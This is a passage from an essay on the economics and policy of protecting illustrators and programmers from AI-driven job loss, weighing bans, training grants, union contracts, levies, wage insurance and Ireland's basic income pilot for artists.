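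Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm leave out the achievements AI makes possible. AI will remove some achievements, but to show that work will become less meaningful overall, Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that AI removes more than it adds. Scripter calls one possibility an "achievement swap". An example might be an artist who uses a coding agent to build an app for teaching perspective, which the artist could never have built alone. Whether the gains outweigh the losses is an empirical question, and Scripter doesn't try to predict the answer.

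Scripter shares the worry about workers who become subservient to AI, but sees their loss as a loss of autonomy. This seems right for an illustrator who copies a generated picture. The illustrator still puts in the hours and uses the skill, but somebody else's software determines what to draw.

Even if making art is good in itself, AI doesn't stop anyone from doing it. People still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and anyone can still paint a picture of a forest that AI could generate in seconds. Much commercial art is also drudgery that few illustrators would do unpaid, such as drawing forty flat figures for an insurance leaflet.

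One argument for protecting artists' jobs is that painting takes time, and people who need other jobs to pay the rent have less of it. Giving artists money or time would address this without requiring anyone to buy their pictures. A better argument is that part of the job's satisfaction comes from being needed. A medical illustrator whose drawing helps a surgeon find an artery has done something that a hobby can't replace. But if AI can draw the artery just as well, the surgeon no longer needs the illustrator, and a rule requiring a human drawing would only make it look as if the surgeon did.

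Many artists accept low pay partly because they enjoy the work, so enjoyment is already part of their reward. If the state tops up their income, a warehouse worker who dislikes his job pays taxes to support someone who likes hers. Artists can answer that the warehouse worker benefits too, because good art benefits even people who never buy any.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to make users pay. Markets produce too little of such goods. A mural is a clear example, and so is a new drawing style, because copyright doesn't protect styles and the inventor can't charge the people who adopt it. AI further weakens the reward for inventing a style by making imitation quicker.

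A book cover is mostly a private good. It helps sell the book, so the publisher has good reason to pay what it is worth. The public-goods argument is therefore a stronger case for grants to artists who try new things than for rules that protect ordinary commissions. It also isn't clear that AI has reduced variety so far. Variety increased on the stock-image site that admitted AI pictures, though generators tend to produce similar images when a request is vague.

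Software has public goods too. Companies worldwide build on open-source components that volunteers maintain without pay. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious security hole in OpenSSL, which protected much of the world's web traffic and had about one full-time developer. Since 2022 the German government has paid people through its Sovereign Tech Fund to maintain such components. The case for this funding is at least as good as the case for arts grants, and the benefit may be easier to measure, since outages and thefts cost money.

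Insecure software also harms people who had no say in it, such as customers whose addresses the online shop leaks. Making the shop pay for the damage would give it a reason to check its code properly. That might create work for programmers, but lawmakers would have no reason to care whether a person or an AI system did the checking, as long as the addresses stayed private.

### Who pays to train beginners

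Simple jobs give people training as well as income. The sociologists Petre and Ticona describe in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I* how the concept artist Karla Ortiz supported herself early in her career by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. She came from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico and says she couldn't have lived as an artist without those jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the top performers. Petre and Ticona reply that top performers usually start out as median ones and improve through years of paid practice.

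The standard economic argument for intervening here is that employers can't keep all the gains from training someone. In an invented example, a software company would lose £30,000 on a graduate during two years of training. The training would add £100,000 to the value of the graduate's later work, but the company expects to keep only £20,000 of that because the graduate may leave or ask for a rise. Hiring the graduate would cost the company £10,000 overall, so it doesn't hire, even though the net gain to everyone would have been £70,000. A grant of slightly more than £10,000 would make hiring worthwhile for the company.

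Graduates could solve the problem by accepting lower pay during training, as apprentices have long done, but some can't afford to, and minimum-wage laws limit how far pay can fall. Training grants are easier to apply to programmers, because there is an employer to receive the money. A café that pays a beginner to draw its menu trains an illustrator unintentionally, and subsidising menus would be hard to justify. A public body could commission beginners itself, for instance to illustrate health leaflets.

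In both trades, the argument for training grants depends on society still needing experienced people in ten or fifteen years. If AI can do the senior engineer's work by then, the grants will have trained people for jobs that no longer exist. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but the grants are fairly cheap compared with finding out too late that there are no experienced engineers left.

### Weavers, typesetters and everyone else

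A ban on AI pictures would hurt many people who would never have hired an artist. Suppose a country banned AI book covers. Seven hundred publishers who could have had an AI cover for £285, all costs included, would instead pay an illustrator £350, losing £65 each, or £45,500 in all. Five thousand self-published novelists who can't afford an illustrator would go without a £20 AI cover that was worth £100 to them, losing £80 each, or £400,000 in all. Illustrators would gain 700 commissions worth £245,000, before counting the time the work takes.

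With these invented numbers, it would be cheaper to give the illustrators £245,000 in cash and let everyone keep using AI. A ban on AI code would do similar harm, since the online shop would go back to buying two useful tools instead of seven. Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that Goldberg and Lam, who studied the stock-image site, conclude that their findings don't support banning generative AI in creative goods. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because publishers can't reliably tell whether a picture came from AI, and a games studio could send the work to a country without the ban.

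But governments seldom make the cash payment. If the choice is between a ban and nothing, illustrators would understandably prefer the ban.

Programmers and illustrators would not be the first workers to lose work to machines without special protection. In 1808 the British Parliament rejected a minimum wage for handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed over the following decades. Typesetters, clerks and translators have since lost work to machines, mostly without special protection. The Economics Observatory reports in an article on automation that the real wages of American men without a degree fell by 10 to 20 per cent between 1980 and 2017. It would be hard to explain to these men why illustrators deserve a protection that factory workers didn't get. The usual answer is that art is special, but a weaver may suspect that people believe this because they know more artists than weavers.

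Neglecting displaced workers in the past doesn't justify neglecting them now. If the weavers deserved help, equal treatment means also helping illustrators, programmers and whoever loses work next. It's also unfair to blame programmers in general for their situation. Witiko accepts that programmers developed AI, but most programmers had nothing to do with it.

A 1974 agreement protected New York's newspaper printers without preserving their occupation. Their union let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting, and the papers guaranteed the existing printers jobs for life. The trade disappeared as its members retired. The deal did nothing for young people who had hoped to become printers. It also relied on employers who could keep paying wages for decades, and an illustrator with thirty clients has no such employer.

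### When economists would intervene

Most economists don't regard a fall in fees as a reason to intervene. If competition from AI pushes the price of a cover from £350 to £285, the illustrator loses £65 and the publisher gains £65, so society as a whole is no poorer. The illustrator may need the £65 more than the publisher does, but taxes and benefits can address that for people in any occupation.

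The economic case for protection is stronger when prices don't reflect all the benefits of an occupation, as with public goods and the training of beginners, and when losses are sudden. If demand for illustrators declined by 2 per cent a year, retirements and lower recruitment could absorb most of it. A fall of 40 per cent in two years would hit people who had spent a decade learning a skill and had no time to learn another. No insurer sells insurance against an occupation becoming obsolete, partly because everyone in it would claim at once, but a government can spread that risk over the whole population.

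This supports insuring people against the loss regardless of their occupation or the cause. An illustrator would then not have to prove that a commission was lost to AI rather than to a rival or a smaller budget. One form is wage insurance, which temporarily pays part of the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. If it paid half, the developer who dropped from $135,980 to $50,980 would receive $42,500 a year, though a real scheme would almost certainly cap the payment well below that. Wage insurance is harder to apply to freelancers, whose incomes go up and down anyway.

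### What unions have won

The clearest protections against AI come from union contracts in film and television, and 2026 brought several new ones. Hollywood's writers approved a four-year contract in April with 90.38 per cent in favour, according to their union, the WGA (2026). It runs until May 2030, and the WGA's summary says that 2023 terms that it didn't amend still apply. These include a rule that a studio can't require a writer to use AI. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that studios must also now give the union written notice if they license writers' work for AI training, though this is weaker than a right to refuse.

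Actors followed in June with a four-year contract that union leaders say protects members against synthetic actors made with AI (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The vote was 91.42 per cent in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. In October the union's members ratified new contracts for television animation (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026), which cover the performers who voice the characters but not the artists who draw them.

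Many artists who design and draw for Los Angeles studios belong to the Animation Guild. Its 2024 contract entitles them to notice and consultation about generative AI, but doesn't prevent studios from using it. Such contracts come closest to helping concept artists, but they apply only at studios that have signed one, and most concept artists work in games.

Even strong unions find it hard to win contract terms on AI. Sam Wheeler, who runs the eastern branch of the writers' union, told Petre and Ticona that media companies resist such terms as stubbornly as they resist paying for health care, even when they have no definite plans for AI. Petre and Ticona suggest that companies facing a technology they don't understand copy each other and want to avoid limiting their future choices.

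Few illustrators have a union that could negotiate for them. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38 per cent of artists worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12 per cent were union members. Fifty-seven per cent felt that their individual bargaining power had declined. One exception is Praxis, an Irish artists' union mentioned in Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025). Britain's Association of Illustrators can advise members on fees but can't call a strike at a publisher.

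Competition law is another obstacle, because freelancers are legally businesses and American illustrators who agreed on a minimum fee would risk a price-fixing case. In 2022 the European Commission said it wouldn't act against collective agreements between self-employed people and much stronger customers, which it defined as those with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. This could cover agreements with a large publisher but not with a café. Australia sets legal minimum pay by industry through "awards", and RMIT's *Australia’s visual and craft arts sector likened to the gig economy* describes a proposal to extend them to more arts workers. Australian artists earned an average of only A$13,937 from their practice in 2023–24.

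Most programmers have an employer, so they could organise more easily than illustrators, but only a few per cent of Americans in computer occupations belong to a union. High pay and plentiful jobs gave them little reason to join one. Testers at ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft owns, did unionise, and in 2023 they won a promise of notice when AI might affect their work. If hiring stays weak, more programmers may want the same, but a union mainly serves people who already have jobs and would do less for graduates looking for work.

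### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tried paying artists directly. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from August 2022 to February 2026. The government gave €325 a week to 2,000 arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. It also followed about 1,000 others who received only a small payment for taking part. Because the recipients were chosen at random, later differences between the two groups are probably due to the weekly payments.

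The scheme evidently protected artistic activity in its first two years, which Feldkircher and O Donnell (2025) assessed in *Basic Income for the Arts*. According to Creatives Unite's summary of their results, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, including 5.3 more hours making work. They also produced 3.9 more pieces of work on average and spent €250 more a month on materials, equipment and workspace. The share of the control group who hadn't worked in the arts for six months rose from 6 to 13.5 per cent, while among recipients it never went above 5.5 per cent.

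The scheme had no statistically significant effect on the price of commissions. Recipients could afford to refuse badly paid work, which should raise prices, but they also produced more, which should lower them. These effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been small. A scheme for every artist in the country could have a larger effect in either direction.

According to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, society received €1.39 for every euro of public money. The state recovered part of its spending through taxes and lower welfare payments, so the net cost was about €72 million. Almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits is the estimated value of recipients' improved wellbeing. Without that €80 million, the return falls to about 28 cents per euro.

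The improvement in wellbeing is a real benefit, but most people on low incomes would feel better with an extra €325 a week, so it isn't a reason to pay artists before, say, people who look after a disabled relative. The argument from public benefit depends on what audiences gained, which the department puts at €16.9 million, about 23 cents per euro, based on what people say they would pay for culture. That method leaves out any value the work might have for people who discover it in fifty years.

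Recipients earned over €500 a month more from art than the control group and about €280 less from other work. Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, praise the trial's rigour but note that the scheme selects people by career, not financial circumstances. They add that a larger scheme might attract more people into the arts, and that these newcomers could respond differently to the money.

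Results from New York are less encouraging about earnings. A programme there gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026) finds that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work, and earned less from both. However, WashU Brown School's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation* reports no reduction in other income. The first study matched recipients with similar artists after the fact, so its comparison is less reliable than the one from Ireland's lottery.

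Ireland has now made its basic income scheme for artists permanent, but each group of 2,000 artists receives the money for only three years. More than 10,000 people applied in 2026. By early December the government had chosen 1,247, and it will fill the remaining places after it has decided all the appeals. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) reports that unsuccessful applicants called the process "maddening" and complained that it lacked transparency. Each place costs €16,900 a year, so paying 10,000 applicants would cost €169 million a year, compared with about €34 million for 2,000.

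Choosing recipients by lottery suits an experiment but insures people poorly. An illustrator who loses her main client in 2027 gets nothing unless she was selected in 2026, while a selected illustrator with plenty of work keeps the payment. The scheme also doesn't restrict AI, so publishers can keep using it to generate covers. *How can artists make ends meet?* (Judah, 2026) presents Ireland and Norway as examples that other countries should learn from, and artists do seem to value the security. But the scheme mainly lets people keep making art as commissions become scarcer.

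### Levies, notice, retraining and income support

A levy on AI could pay for schemes like this. At one cent per picture, OpenAI alone would owe about $2 billion a year if people kept making pictures at the same rate. Like licence fees of that size, the levy would be too small to bring back commissions. A levy large enough to do so would end almost every other use of image generators.

The nearest British proposal is the Smart Fund, which would raise money for artists through collective licensing. FAD Magazine (2024) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended it in April 2024, along with a commissioner to represent freelancers. Germany already has a levy on human work. Clients who hire freelance artists pay about 5 per cent of the fee towards the artists' social insurance, or €17.50 on a €350 cover. A client who generates the cover with AI pays no levy, so the system slightly favours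 AI. Charging the levy on AI pictures too would remove that advantage and help to fund the insurance as commissions decline.

Requiring notice of layoffs costs less than protecting occupations. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally announce large layoffs 60 days ahead, and in November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. These reports would help economists if companies know which layoffs AI caused and are willing to admit it. But they would miss most of the job losses among young programmers, which came from employers hiring fewer people, and all of the lost work among freelance illustrators, whose clients can switch to AI without laying anyone off.

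It is hard to choose what to retrain people for. A few years ago, many people would have told a struggling illustrator to learn to code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects 10 per cent more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, and 3 per cent fewer people in the category that includes illustrators, partly because of competition from AI. But employers have been hiring fewer entry-level programmers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Race Between Education & Technology* describes a scenario in which AI advances so fast that even people with advanced education struggle to find work. More education wouldn't help much in that case. Retraining makes sense when one trade is declining and others are growing, but a 50-year-old illustrator might reasonably prefer to receive the money that retraining would cost.

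The table shows who could use each kind of help. The entries are rough, and they describe typical cases.

| Kind of help | Freelance illustrator | Concept artist in a studio | Salaried programmer | Graduate without a first job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract with AI terms | Rarely | If the studio has a union | Rarely | No |
| Artists' basic income | If selected | If eligible and selected | No | Only as an artist, if selected |
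| Levy that funds artists | Yes | Perhaps | No | Only as an artist |
| Notice of layoffs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subsidy for training beginners | Seldom | As a beginner | As a beginner | Yes |
| Wage insurance | With difficulty | Yes | Yes | No |
| General income support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

General income support reaches everyone because it depends on income, not occupation. Nobody has to decide whether a tattoo artist is an artist, or whether AI caused a loss. Its weakness is political. King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help* notes that support for a basic income in Finland dropped significantly when people heard about the taxes it would require. Ireland's scheme began after the pandemic lockdowns, when many people had come to appreciate the arts, and it was small enough to be affordable. Voters may be more willing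 to support 2,000 artists than everyone who loses work, even though the argument for helping everyone is better.
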